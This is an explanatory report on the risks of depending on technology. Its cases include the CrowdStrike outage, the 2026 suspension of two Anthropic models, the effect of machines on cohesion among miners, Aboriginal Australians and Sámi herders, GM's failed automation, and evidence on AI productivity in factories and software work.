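CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent out an update meant to detect newly observed attack methods. A logic error in the update crashed Windows, as CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* (2024) explains. The company corrected the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair by hand the machines that had already crashed. By 29 July about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

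Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. They mattered because they belonged to organizations that run many critical services. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimated that the outage disrupted 124 Fortune 500 companies, including every airline on the list, and cost them $5.4 billion. This excludes Microsoft, smaller firms and knock-on losses. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) put the average cost at $44 million per affected company, ranging from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines.

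Parametrix sells insurance against such outages, and its total comes from its own model. Parametrix expected insurers to cover only 10% to 20% of the loss. Fortune (2024) reported two other estimates of total insured losses, one of $300 million to $1 billion and one of $400 million to $1.5 billion.

In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) used internet scans to monitor 2,232 US hospitals and detected disruptions at 759 of them immediately after the CrowdStrike update. Of the 1,098 disrupted services they examined, 239 directly concerned patient care, such as access to health records, scans or fetal monitoring. Most of the services whose recovery they timed came back within six hours, but 8% were down for more than two days. The scans could not detect whether any patients were harmed or whether staff had found workarounds.

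Many organizations escaped:

- Mac and Linux computers did not use the faulty file. Software companies, which mostly run Linux on their cloud servers, had less trouble than airlines, hospitals and banks.
- Some Windows machines escaped because they were very old or switched off. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) exempted Windows 7 and Server 2008 R2, along with any machine that came online after the correction.
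- China was largely unaffected because few organizations there use CrowdStrike, according to BBC's *How China swerved worst of global tech meltdown*. The failures there were mainly at foreign organizations, including international hotel chains.

Some of CrowdStrike's own customers also escaped disruption. Nearly 60% of Fortune 500 companies were customers, but Parametrix counted disruption at only about 25% of the Fortune 500. The update went out shortly after midnight on the US east coast, when many office computers may have been off.

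China's organizations still used cloud computing and security software, but they bought it from other suppliers, such as Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. A faulty update from one of them could cause a similar outage in China. Using different suppliers limits how far a single fault can spread but does not make faults rarer. An outage that stops most competitors in an industry at once may give none of them an advantage.

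An organization that had rejected Falcon to avoid such an outage could easily have ended up worse off. When a cyberattack forces a hospital to work without its systems, the disruption lasts more than 24 days on average and costs about $10 million, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. Security software that lowers the yearly chance of such an attack by one percentage point therefore saves an average of $100,000 a year. The $5.4 billion loss was about 0.03% of the Fortune 500's annual revenue. The gross loss from this shared dependency was serious, but nothing in these figures suggests that using CrowdStrike left its customers weaker overall.

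### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

An AI model that runs on its developer's computers can become unavailable to every customer at once. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

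The government's letter did not explain its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could find. When access returned on 1 July, the government had still not told the company why it had imposed the controls (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access as Commerce Department Lifts Export*).

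Customers therefore lost the models for 19 days. Software that relied on Fable 5 began returning errors. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order*, a post for programmers, advised switching to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6 and keeping another company's model tested and ready. We don't know how many customers did this or what the interruption cost them. Organizations that used Mythos 5 may have had more difficulty, because Anthropic had no other model as strong. The order also created legal work. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality.

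The damage was probably limited because few customers had had time to become dependent on Fable. Anthropic had released it widely only that week, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline to comply* (2026). A firm that had used such a model for years, and had stopped training people to do the work, would have found the 19 days much harder. The episode is good evidence that a supplier can, within hours, lose the ability to serve its customers, but weak evidence of how much a withdrawal would hurt an organization that relied heavily on the model.

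It also supports part of the case for building AI rather than buying it. A government that depends on an American model now has an example of the US government cutting off foreigners without notice or explanation. Few states can afford to build a frontier model, but a government could also protect itself by downloading a model with openly published weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and running it on its own computers. Even if that model is weaker, it may be good enough for a three-week interruption.

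### What a backup costs

In the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have made the skill unnecessary, the US Naval Academy cut its full course in celestial navigation (finding a ship's position from the sun and stars). In 2015 it reintroduced brief lessons as a backup, mainly out of concern about cyberattacks. A sextant, which measures the angle between a star and the horizon, works without satellites or a computer network, so an attack on those cannot disable it.

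With the backup method, a skilled navigator in good conditions can find a ship's position to within a mile or two, whereas satellite navigation is accurate to within metres. The navigator also needs a clear sky and a visible horizon. This accuracy is enough to cross an ocean but not to guide a missile, so the Navy has protected only part of what it would lose without satellites. The training takes little classroom time, partly because merchant officers still learned the skill for their licences, so there were people who could teach it.

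A backup is worth having if it costs less per year than the losses it prevents in an average year. If an outage like CrowdStrike's happened once in ten years and a backup halved the damage, then at Parametrix's average figures an airline could spend up to about $7 million a year on the backup, but a manufacturer only $300,000. Both assumptions are invented, and the true frequency is hard to estimate because such outages are rare. Still, the difference between the two industries suggests that many firms can reasonably do without an expensive backup.

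The calculation also assumes that the backup works when the main system fails. Hospitals have procedures for working without computers, but Tully and colleagues note that hospitals are often poorly prepared to use these procedures, and that using them raises the risk of medical error. Staff need to practise, which takes time away from patients. A second AI supplier is a poor backup if the same government can restrict both. Anthropic warned that applying the standard used for Fable 5 to the whole industry would halt essentially all new releases by the leading developers.

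Some safeguards make the technology less useful. After the outage, CrowdStrike said it would release such updates in stages, so that a fault would show up on a few machines before it reached the rest. Customers who get an update last wait longer for protection against new attacks.

Rebuilding can also take longer than the adopter has. SIGAR points out that South Korea needed decades to develop security forces that could sustain themselves. In Afghanistan, Kabul fell about three months after the maintenance contractors began to withdraw.

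## Loss of cohesion inside communities and work groups

People who need one another's help have a reason to stay on good terms. A tool that lets each of them work faster alone can remove that reason. Suppose the junior editors at a small publisher used to take difficult sentences to a senior colleague and now ask an AI system instead. They get answers sooner, and the editing may improve. But the senior editor no longer hears what the others are working on, so she can't help when one of them falls behind. She also loses some of her standing as the person who knew the answers, and the juniors no longer owe her favours.

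Such changes can reduce cohesion even if nobody loses a skill. Trust is hard to measure, so researchers have mostly studied its effects, such as absence from work, careless treatment of colleagues, and how often households help each other.

### Coal miners on the longwall

Before mechanization, many British miners worked short stretches of coal in small groups that organized themselves. Coal-cutting machines and conveyor belts made it practical to work a single long face, called a longwall. Managers divided the job by task and by shift. One shift cut under the coal, the next loaded it onto the conveyor, and a third moved the equipment forward for the following day.

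Eric Trist, of the Tavistock Institute in London, and Kenneth Bamforth, a former miner, argued in *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting* (1951) that the longwall method destroyed the groups on which safety and output had depended. In the old groups, men chose their workmates, did the whole job together and shared the pay. On the longwall, each man depended on about 40 others, most of whom he could neither see nor help, because they worked on other shifts or far along the face. Men blamed the other shifts for their difficulties and stayed away from work. Trist and Bamforth concluded that engineers should design the machinery and the work group together. But the machines and the division of labour had arrived at the same time, so the study could not separate their effects.

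In a later Tavistock study, *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwalls in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and the same jobs. The "conventional" longwall had 38 men in 14 groups, each responsible for one task and paid separately for it. On the "composite" longwall, 41 men formed a single team and shared their pay equally. They moved between tasks and shifts on a rota they had drawn up themselves, and a shift that finished early started on the next task.

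On the conventional longwall, the men who cut the coal were paid by the yard and left some of the coal for the next group to dig out. The men who loaded it were paid by the ton and cared little whether their roof supports would hinder the next shift. The men who moved the equipment left old supports in the path of the cutting machine. Work outside the main tasks took 32% of the men's time. Only 7 percentage points of this were unavoidable, and the other 25 came from work the groups created for one another. Nobody objected, because management paid each group extra for dealing with problems the others had left. On the composite longwall, the men had no reason to leave problems for a later shift, since 42% of their possible earnings depended on the whole team's output. Such extra work took less than 1% of their time.

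| Measure | Conventional | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Absence for all reasons, share of shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Absence with no reason given | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Absence after accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Work behind schedule after the loading shift | 69% of cycles | 5% of cycles |
| Weeks before the team first lost a cut | 12 | 65 |
| Output per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

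The composite team produced 51% more coal per man, but it also had a thicker seam and better haulage. Its lead falls to about 22% when output is measured against what the researchers estimated each face could have produced.

This comparison covered one face of each kind, and Trist and colleagues expected the best conventional faces to outperform the weakest composite ones. The composite miners had also chosen their own teammates, so they may have been unusually cooperative. Their face had both shared pay and job rotation, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

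A second comparison partly addresses the objection about teammates, because both teams had chosen their own members. The composite longwall and an adjacent one had the same machinery, the same pay agreement and equally qualified teams. Both teams shared their pay, but the composite team rotated its men between tasks, while the other kept most men at one task. The rotating team consistently extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal. When the work became much heavier in the last five months, one-day absences doubled in the team with fixed jobs but hardly changed in the rotating team, which could spread the worst work among more people.

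A mechanized longwall team could therefore be cohesive. Most of the damage on the conventional face came from how managers had divided and paid for the work, and the same machine did much less harm where one team was responsible for the whole cycle. Neither comparison included miners who worked without the machines, so the comparisons do not show whether mechanization left even the conventional teams weaker overall.

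The conventional system remained more common even though the composite system worked so well, in part because managers did not recognize the problem. The manager of the conventional pit had recommended its seam to the researchers as a normal, well-established operation, and he and his superiors at first refused to believe that the organization of the team was to blame. Comparing it with neighbouring faces would not have revealed the loss, since most worked in the same way. The composite system also took power away from managers. Negotiations over it lasted a year, and the manager of the composite pit later said, "Now, I don't know that I have these faces in my pit." Several first-line supervisors felt that their jobs had vanished, because the composite agreement had seven items instead of 170 and they no longer had to settle disputes over the old price list.

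In *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, Allsop and Wray argue that British miners kept much of their autonomy even as their pay changed and several new technologies were introduced. The miners lost it only when full automation arrived, with surveillance systems that let managers see how they worked. This history fits poorly with the idea that the longwall ended self-managing groups. If they are right, some technologies leave an organization less choice than the longwall did, though managers still decide whether to install surveillance.

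### Steel axes on Cape York Peninsula

The anthropologist Lauriston Sharp spent 29 months between 1933 and 1935 with the Yir Yoront and neighbouring Aboriginal peoples in northern Australia. His article *Steel Axes for Stone Age Australians* (1952) became a classic account of how a better tool can upset a society. *Of acts and axes* (Taylor, 1984), a study of the same region, sets out Sharp's argument in detail.

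Men, women and children all used stone axes, but only men made and owned them. The stone came from quarries about 650 kilometres to the south. A chain of trading partners passed it north in exchange for spears tipped with stingray barbs, usually at large ceremonies. Older men controlled this trade, so a woman or young man who needed an axe had to borrow one from an older male relative. Kinship rules determined whom they could ask, and each loan reminded both people of the lender's authority over the borrower.

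Steel axes lasted longer than stone ones and were easier to sharpen. Some came from cattle stations, but most came from the Mitchell River mission, which sold them in its store, paid workers with them and gave them away at festivals. Missionaries gave axes to anyone they thought deserving, including women and even children. The older men distrusted the missionaries and often received none, so some of them had to borrow from younger relatives or women. The older men also needed their trading partners less, so they had one less reason to attend the ceremonies.

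Older men lost status, but women and young men gained freedom. Much of the cohesion that Sharp saw disappearing had depended on women and young men having to ask older men for permission.

Sharp thought the damage would spread to religion. Myths linked animals, places and objects to particular clans, and the stone axe belonged to the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan. No myth explained the steel axe or the many other European goods that were arriving. Sharp wrote that the steel axe was undermining the entire culture, and he predicted that people would abandon their whole system of belief.

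No such collapse took place at Edward River, a settlement founded in 1938 where many of the people Sharp had studied went to live. Taylor did fieldwork there between 1968 and 1975 and again in 1988, and reports in *Goods and Gods* that adults and children could still name the main totems of their clans. People had added to a myth about a fire in a great grass hut to explain the origin of white people, who were the first to jump clear of the flames. After the government built permanent houses, people could no longer abandon a home when somebody died in it, so they developed a ceremony of dancing and mourning to make it fit to live in again. Some rituals did disappear, including the large initiation ceremonies, last held there in 1946, but when Taylor arrived, men still owned the axes and women still had to borrow them.

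Taylor thinks Sharp overestimated how tightly the beliefs depended on one another and mistook a short period of anxiety over the supply of European goods for the start of a breakdown. Edward River is an imperfect test of Sharp's prediction because most of the Yir Yoront settled at another mission, Kowanyama, but Taylor argues that Sharp's reasoning applied equally to the neighbouring groups who made up most of Edward River's population.

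Colonial pressure makes it very hard to isolate the effect of the axes. In the 1860s, armed drovers taking cattle through the region killed, by their own count, at least 30 people in one clash. Settlers began to take up land for cattle around the lower Mitchell River in the 1880s. From 1905 the mission tried to draw people, especially the young, out of the bush and into villages. The missionaries who handed out axes also offered young people food, schooling and a life outside their elders' control. Sharp himself treated the axe as a symbol of this wider process.

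By 1988 Edward River had severe social problems, including alcohol abuse, violence and the neglect of children and old people. Taylor does not try to explain them in his follow-up. Half a century of outsiders running the settlement and controlling most of its jobs seems a more likely cause than steel axes. The case is good evidence that a tool can quickly change who has to ask whom for help, but not that such a change destroys a community.

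### Snowmobiles among the Skolt Sámi

In *The Snowmobile Revolution* (1973), the American anthropologist Pertti Pelto describes a change that involved more money, the adoption of snowmobiles by the Skolt Sámi of Sevettijärvi in north-eastern Finland, who had herded reindeer on skis and with reindeer sleds. Helander-Renvall's *Logical Adaptation to Modern Technology* draws on Pelto's work and on later interviews in the neighbouring district of Kaldoaivi, where herding by snowmobile began.

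A schoolteacher brought the first snowmobile to the area in late 1961, mainly for fishing trips and carrying wood. The Kaldoaivi herders bought two for experiments in 1962. The next year, herders from another district were having trouble gathering their animals, so they hired men and machines from Kaldoaivi. They were so impressed that they bought their own. By the winter of 1963–64 the northern districts had 60 snowmobiles, and about two years later they had 335.

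The machines let herders find and gather scattered reindeer quickly, which left them more time with their families. Herders could also hold more roundups in a season, according to Müller-Wille, who studied the same change in Utsjoki, the municipality that includes part of Kaldoaivi. Young men in particular welcomed the chance to earn a reputation as herders.

But a snowmobile needed fuel, spare parts and repairs, which all cost cash. Pelto called this growing reliance on outside supplies "de-localization". Herders slaughtered more of their reindeer, which gradually used up the smaller herds. Wealthy herders had bought the first machines and could afford to maintain them, so they could take part in all the work that makes a herd grow. Many poorer herders gave up herding. Pelto concluded that a fairly equal community had split into richer and poorer groups. He also found that Sámi without a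 machine borrowed one from a richer neighbour, much as Yir Yoront women had borrowed axes from older men.

As more herders bought snowmobiles, skis became harder to use in joint work, so even herders who disliked the machines came under strong pressure to buy one. Those who did not found it hard to carry on, though many of them could not afford a machine and so had not strictly chosen to abstain. The race argument describes the individual herder's situation fairly well. The community as a whole, however, gained speed but lost herders and became less equal. Adopting the snowmobile was thus necessary for each herder but partly harmful to the group, and no rival group of herders on skis had forced the change.

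Later research attributes the decline only partly to the machines. Itkonen (2018), in *Changing Work Patterns of the Skolt Sámi*, reports that in 1951 the whole Skolt Sámi population of Sevettijärvi lived at least partly from reindeer. By 2002 only 25% of its 220 Skolt Sámi were involved in herding. Itkonen names two main causes of cultural change among the herders, the mechanization of herding and the concentration of reindeer among fewer owners. The Finnish state encouraged this concentration after the country joined the European Union in 1995, by paying subsidies only to owners of larger herds. The minimum was 80 reindeer, which in 2002 excluded 18 of the 41 active herding households. Among local herders, 85% objected to the policy.

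Herders kept helping one another for decades after the snowmobile arrived. During fieldwork for a thesis published in 2012, Itkonen counted 19 positive forms of cooperation. For example, herders sorting reindeer in an enclosure looked after absent owners' animals without payment. People gave free help expecting that someone in the community, not necessarily the person they had helped, would help them later. Since 2002, as herds have grown, more households have sorted their reindeer with their own workers and exchanged less help with others. This timing suggests that the subsidy policy weakened cooperation at least as much as the machines did. However, the machines may have made cooperation easier to weaken by driving out poorer herders in the 1960s.

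The effects also varied by region. Stammler (2009), in *Mobile Phone Revolution in the Tundra*, found that snowmobiles had not transformed nomadic herders' lives in northern Russia as they had in Finland. Distances were long, and fuel and spare parts were hard to get. Herders there already controlled their animals from sleds, so snowmobiles improved their work less than that of Finnish herders on skis. Soviet planners also preferred to move people by aircraft and tracked vehicles. Stammler thinks that blaming mechanized transport alone for the changes in northern cultures overstates the case. Nakada (2021), in *Reindeer Sleds and Snowmobiles*, likewise argues from four cases in the Russian republic of Sakha that snowmobiles do not transform herding everywhere. These comparisons are weaker than the one between the longwalls, since both mining teams used their machines fully, while the Russian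 nomads may have escaped disruption partly because they depended on snowmobiles less.

### AI in the workplace

Office workers who use AI can make extra work for one another, much as the miners did. Suppose an employee saves two hours by having an AI system write a report, but three colleagues then spend an hour each finding and correcting its mistakes. The group has lost an hour, while the employee's own figures show a gain. The colleagues may also stop trusting what the employee gives them. The mining comparison suggests that these problems will be more common where a firm rewards individual output, and less common where the employee shares responsibility for the finished work. This is an inference from coal mining in the 1950s and needs testing in offices.

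In *A growing number of scientists, engineers and tech workers have seen colleagues*, an October article on the news site TechRadar, Hale (2026) reports that more people in these fields have watched colleagues leave after AI changed their work "beyond recognition". This evidence is second-hand, so it may miss a colleague's actual reasons for resigning, and several witnesses can describe the same departure. Resignation records from similar teams with and without AI would be more informative.

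In *The Jersey Pump Principle*, an opinion article in Fortune, Dressel (2026) asserts that front-line workers, especially younger ones, increasingly admit to sabotaging their employers' AI projects. He names no survey, so it is unclear how many people answered, what counted as sabotage or who paid for the research. He also runs an agency that helps companies use their own history, which gives him a commercial interest in recommending historical lessons to executives. Still, his explanation is plausible, since employees who expect AI to bring them higher quotas or redundancy have little reason to make it succeed. In that case the resistance would reflect distrust of management and would not show that AI had damaged relations among workers.

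One of Dressel's historical examples shows that an employer can adopt a very productive technology and still struggle to keep its staff. In 1913 Henry Ford's moving assembly line cut the time to build a Model T from 12.5 hours to 93 minutes. The work was so monotonous that turnover reached 370% that year, and Ford had to hire more than 50,000 people to maintain a workforce of 14,000. In 1914 Ford raised pay to $5 a day, double the usual industry wage, and shortened the shift by an hour. Far fewer workers left, and profits nearly doubled within two years, though demand for cheap cars was also growing fast.

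Ford kept the monotonous jobs and paid people to put up with them. According to Dressel, Toyota later changed the terms of the work by guaranteeing its workers' employment, giving each of them a cord that could stop the whole line, and involving them in improving the robots with engineers. Ford could afford its solution because its new technology had cut assembly time by almost 90%. Most firms that adopt AI expect far smaller gains. The executives in the four-country survey described earlier predicted that productivity would rise by an average of 1.4% over three years, which is far too little to pay for a doubling of wages.

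## Failed automation in firms, and temporary loss told apart from lasting loss

Some firms spend heavily on automation and get little back, at least in the first few years. In 1980 General Motors (GM), the largest American carmaker, lost $763 million, its second annual loss in 72 years. According to Armstrong and Shah in *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots*, GM's chief executive, Roger Smith, returned from visiting a Toyota factory convinced that the company had to automate to compete. In 1982 GM announced a "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan, where 4,000 robots would run production.

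### General Motors and NUMMI

GM spent $42 billion between 1980 and 1987 on re-equipping old factories and building seven new ones, according to a University of Texas at Austin web project that draws on press reports from the time. Robots accounted for only part of that sum. The project's page *GM's Plants* describes the Detroit-Hamtramck plant, which opened in 1985, cost $500 million, and had 260 robots and 50 driverless carts for carrying parts.

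Some of the robots at GM's Hamtramck plant smashed cars or dismembered each other. Others fitted the wrong parts or sprayed paint everywhere, and the carts often broke down, according to the project's page *Results*. Computers monitored the machinery but produced more data than workers could read, so nobody adjusted the robots in time. Many of GM's high-tech plants ran below capacity for a year or more after they opened.

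GM had closed its plant in Fremont, California, in 1982 after years of strikes. A union official who had overseen the plant later said that people considered its workers the worst in the American car industry, according to Autoblog's *This is How Toyota Taught GM How To Build Cars*. In 1984 GM and Toyota reopened it as a joint venture, New United Motor Manufacturing (NUMMI), which Toyota managed. NUMMI hired mostly workers from the old plant, and the same union represented them.

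At NUMMI, Toyota's managers simplified the job categories, organized workers into teams and gave them more power to stop the line when they saw a problem. They did not turn the plant into a high-tech factory, yet it became as productive as GM's high-tech plants, according to the Texas project's page *Failure Reasons*. It did so with much less equipment, which made it the better investment. Toyota adopted robots selectively, using them widely for welding but leaving most of the final assembly to people.

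The old Fremont plant helps separate the effect of robots from that of management. It had GM's management and few robots, and it did badly. Hamtramck added robots without a matching change in management, and it also did badly at first. NUMMI did well with new management and many of Fremont's workers. This suggests that management mattered more than robots, and that the workers were not the main problem at Fremont.

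Labour relations changed at NUMMI along with management, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The workers had lost their jobs when the old plant closed, which gave them a strong reason to make the new one succeed. NUMMI also built a small car that Toyota already made in Japan, while Hamtramck had to launch new luxury models on new machinery. No plant in the comparison combined Toyota's management with Hamtramck's robots, and such a plant might have outperformed both.

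GM's share of the US market fell from 46% in 1980 to 20% in 2009, when the company went bankrupt. Helper and Henderson (2014) argue in *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* that the usual explanation, the cost of health care and other benefits for GM's workers and retirees, is seriously incomplete. These costs came to about $1,600 a car in 2005 but would have been about $800 if GM had kept its 1980 market share, according to slides by Henderson and Helper (2016), *Relational Contracts & the Decline of General Motors*. They attribute the loss of share partly to badly designed cars that cost more to develop and build than Japanese ones. Helper and Henderson also discuss deeper causes, including GM's habit of treating its workers and suppliers as interchangeable.

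Little evidence suggests that the robots destroyed skill, security or trust that GM would otherwise have had. The company paid a great deal for a benefit that came late and was smaller than expected. This is still evidence against the premise that adoption makes an organization stronger, but it is a different kind of evidence from deskilling.

### Early losses as an investment

A defender of GM's strategy could reply that a new technology often costs money before it earns any. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips or lags before it climbs. They attribute it to investments that accounts don't record, such as training and new ways of organizing work.

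Suppose a factory has 100 workers who each make ten chairs a day. It buys new machines and takes ten workers off production for a year to redesign the work around them. Output falls from 1,000 chairs a day to 900, and measured productivity falls from ten chairs per worker to nine. The accounts include the ten workers' wages but not the value of the new design, so they understate what the workforce has produced. The next year all 100 workers return to production and make 1,150 chairs a day. Measured productivity rises by 28%, which overstates the improvement because the accounts still omit the factory's investment in the design.

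The factory gives up 100 chairs a day for a year and then gains 150 a day, so it recovers its loss in eight months. If the redesign fails, output goes back to 1,000 a day and the loss is permanent. The accounts look the same in both cases during the first year.

National statistics show similar delays. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?* reports that steam technology took nearly 50 years to raise measured US productivity. In the first 25 years after the development of the electric motor and the internal combustion engine, productivity grew by less than 1.5% a year.

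The economic historian Paul David explained in 1990 why factories took so long to benefit from electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Owners placed machines where the shafts could reach them and often stacked the work on several floors to keep the shafts short. The whole system had to turn even when only a few machines were in use.

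At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but left the work much as it was. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, run only the ones they needed, and move production into lighter single-storey buildings with room for overhead cranes.

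Few owners wanted to scrap a factory that still made money, so many waited until their old buildings and machines wore out. Electricity also had to become cheaper, and engineers and architects had to learn how to design for it. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899 and more than half about 20 years later. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s, and David calculated that growth in motor capacity could account statistically for about half of the acceleration.

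This history is a strong reason not to judge a technology by its first few years. But without a deadline, a firm that is still losing money can always use the J-curve to excuse its failure by claiming that its recovery lies ahead. National productivity can also recover even if a particular firm never does, because new factories can replace old ones whose owners spent their money on the wrong design.

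### AI in American factories

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for a J-curve in individual manufacturers. They worked with the US Census Bureau and used a 2021 survey of about 28,500 plants and data on about 55,000 firms in 2012 and 2017. They followed the firms' growth to 2021. The data predate the spread of generative AI and cover uses such as checking products with cameras and predicting when machines will need maintenance.

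The researchers estimated the early effect in three ways. Each figure below is the change in productivity that went with one standard deviation (a statistical measure of spread) more AI use:

- Among plants in 2021 with similar size, industry, equipment, management and other digital tools, heavier users of AI were 1.33% less productive.
- Within the same firm, productivity fell by about 2% between 2012, when the researchers assume that essentially no firm used AI, and 2017.
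- Among plants that used AI only because they did not lack the expertise, the estimated loss was about 44%.

The last figure is easy to misread because it is extrapolated from a small difference in AI use. To better isolate AI's effect, McElheran and colleagues compared plants that named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with plants that did not. The second group used slightly more AI, by 0.08 standard deviations, and had about 6% lower output. If AI caused the whole difference in output, an increase of a full standard deviation, about 12 times as large, would cut output per worker by more than half. Adjusting for the plants' capital reduces the loss to 44%. The estimate applies to the roughly 3% of plants whose AI use depended on their expertise.

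Multiplying by 12 also magnifies any error. If the plants that reported no shortage of expertise were 1% less productive for some unrelated reason, the true loss would be about 37%. McElheran and colleagues checked two groups, single-plant firms and workshops that make small custom orders, in which expertise made no significant difference to AI use. It made no significant difference to output there either, which supports their method. But an earlier version of the paper put the loss at around 60 percentage points, according to MIT Sloan's *The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*. The evidence for an early loss is therefore much better than the evidence for its size. Earlier productivity also did not predict AI use, according to *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), so struggling plants were not simply more likely to try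 it.

Plants more than 25 years old accounted for most of the loss. As they used more AI, they dropped established practices such as reviewing performance figures with front-line workers and making sure everyone knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues estimate that dropping these practices explains about half of the older plants' fall in productivity. Many of the practices came from Toyota's way of running factories and were part of what had made NUMMI work.

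The researchers' estimates imply that AI use was associated with higher productivity in firms less than about 13 years old and lower productivity in older ones. Firms that aimed to expand into new markets also lost less. In companies with several plants, AI use at one plant was associated with much higher output per worker at the others, so a company could gain overall despite a loss at one plant.

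Some of the loss came from real disruption, not just from gaps in the accounts. Plants that used more AI held more half-finished goods, acquired more robots and employed fewer people.

There was some recovery among firms that survived to 2021. Those with more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years, by 0.8% in employment, 0.5% in sales and 0.3% in sales per worker. Faster growth does not mean they returned to their earlier level, though MIT Sloan's summary describes adopters as outperforming other firms. An extra 0.3% makes up less than a fifth of a 2% loss, and at that pace a full recovery would take more than 20 years. This comparison is rough because the two figures measure productivity differently, and the J-curve theory predicts that gains will accelerate. But the growth figures leave out firms that closed before 2021, which may make the recovery look better than it was. McElheran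 and colleagues warn that the long-term effects could be less favorable than their estimates.

### Programmers and software firms

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid the use of AI.

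The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%, so a firm that asked them whether the tool was helping would have got the wrong answer.

The slowdown may have been temporary. Only 44% of the programmers had previously used Cursor, the AI code editor they mainly used in the trial. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the original trial.

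| Experiment | Programmers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR (2026) considers the later results unreliable and probably too low. More programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. An outside analysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the programmers had expected AI to help a lot.

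METR's other measurements give larger gains but rest on weaker comparisons. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value. METR (2026) also had an AI model estimate how long seven staff members' tasks would have taken without AI, and the results were about 1.5 to 13 times as long as with AI.

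In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared people who used Fable 5 with people who used the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Everyone in the experiment used AI, so it does not measure the benefit of adoption, but it suggests that an adopter's results can improve quickly just because its supplier releases a better model.

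Faster programmers do not always make a firm more productive. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares early adopters of AI agents with firms that adopted them later or not at all, using data on 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The agents increased code output by 30%, but the number of finished tasks and projects did not rise significantly, and Chen and Stratton rule out an increase of more than 12%. Code review had become the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes for revision.

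Less is public about the companies that develop the most advanced AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### Telling a dip from a lasting loss

A firm whose productivity has fallen can't know whether it will recover, but it can check whether it is making the changes that recovery would require. Electric motors raised productivity once owners rearranged their factories around them. A software firm whose programmers write 30% more code with a new tool needs a faster way to review that code. A firm that has bought a tool and changed nothing else has little reason to expect the upward part of the J-curve.

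GM does badly on this test. It bought the robots but kept its narrowly defined jobs and its arm's-length dealings with suppliers. *Relational Contracts and the Decline of General Motors* (Organizations and Markets, 2014) contrasts these practices with Toyota's emphasis on solving problems on the shop floor. From 1984, GM could study a better system in a plant it partly owned, yet it kept losing market share for another 25 years.

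A firm also needs to know whether its people are still losing the ability to work without the tool. Output alone can mislead, because in Caosun and Aral's model of permanent loss it rises first and falls later, the reverse of a J-curve. A firm whose output is down can still go back to working without the tool if its people's unaided ability is steady, but going back becomes harder every year if both are falling. Both may have been falling at the older plants in the census data, since they were dropping the routines through which workers shared what they knew.

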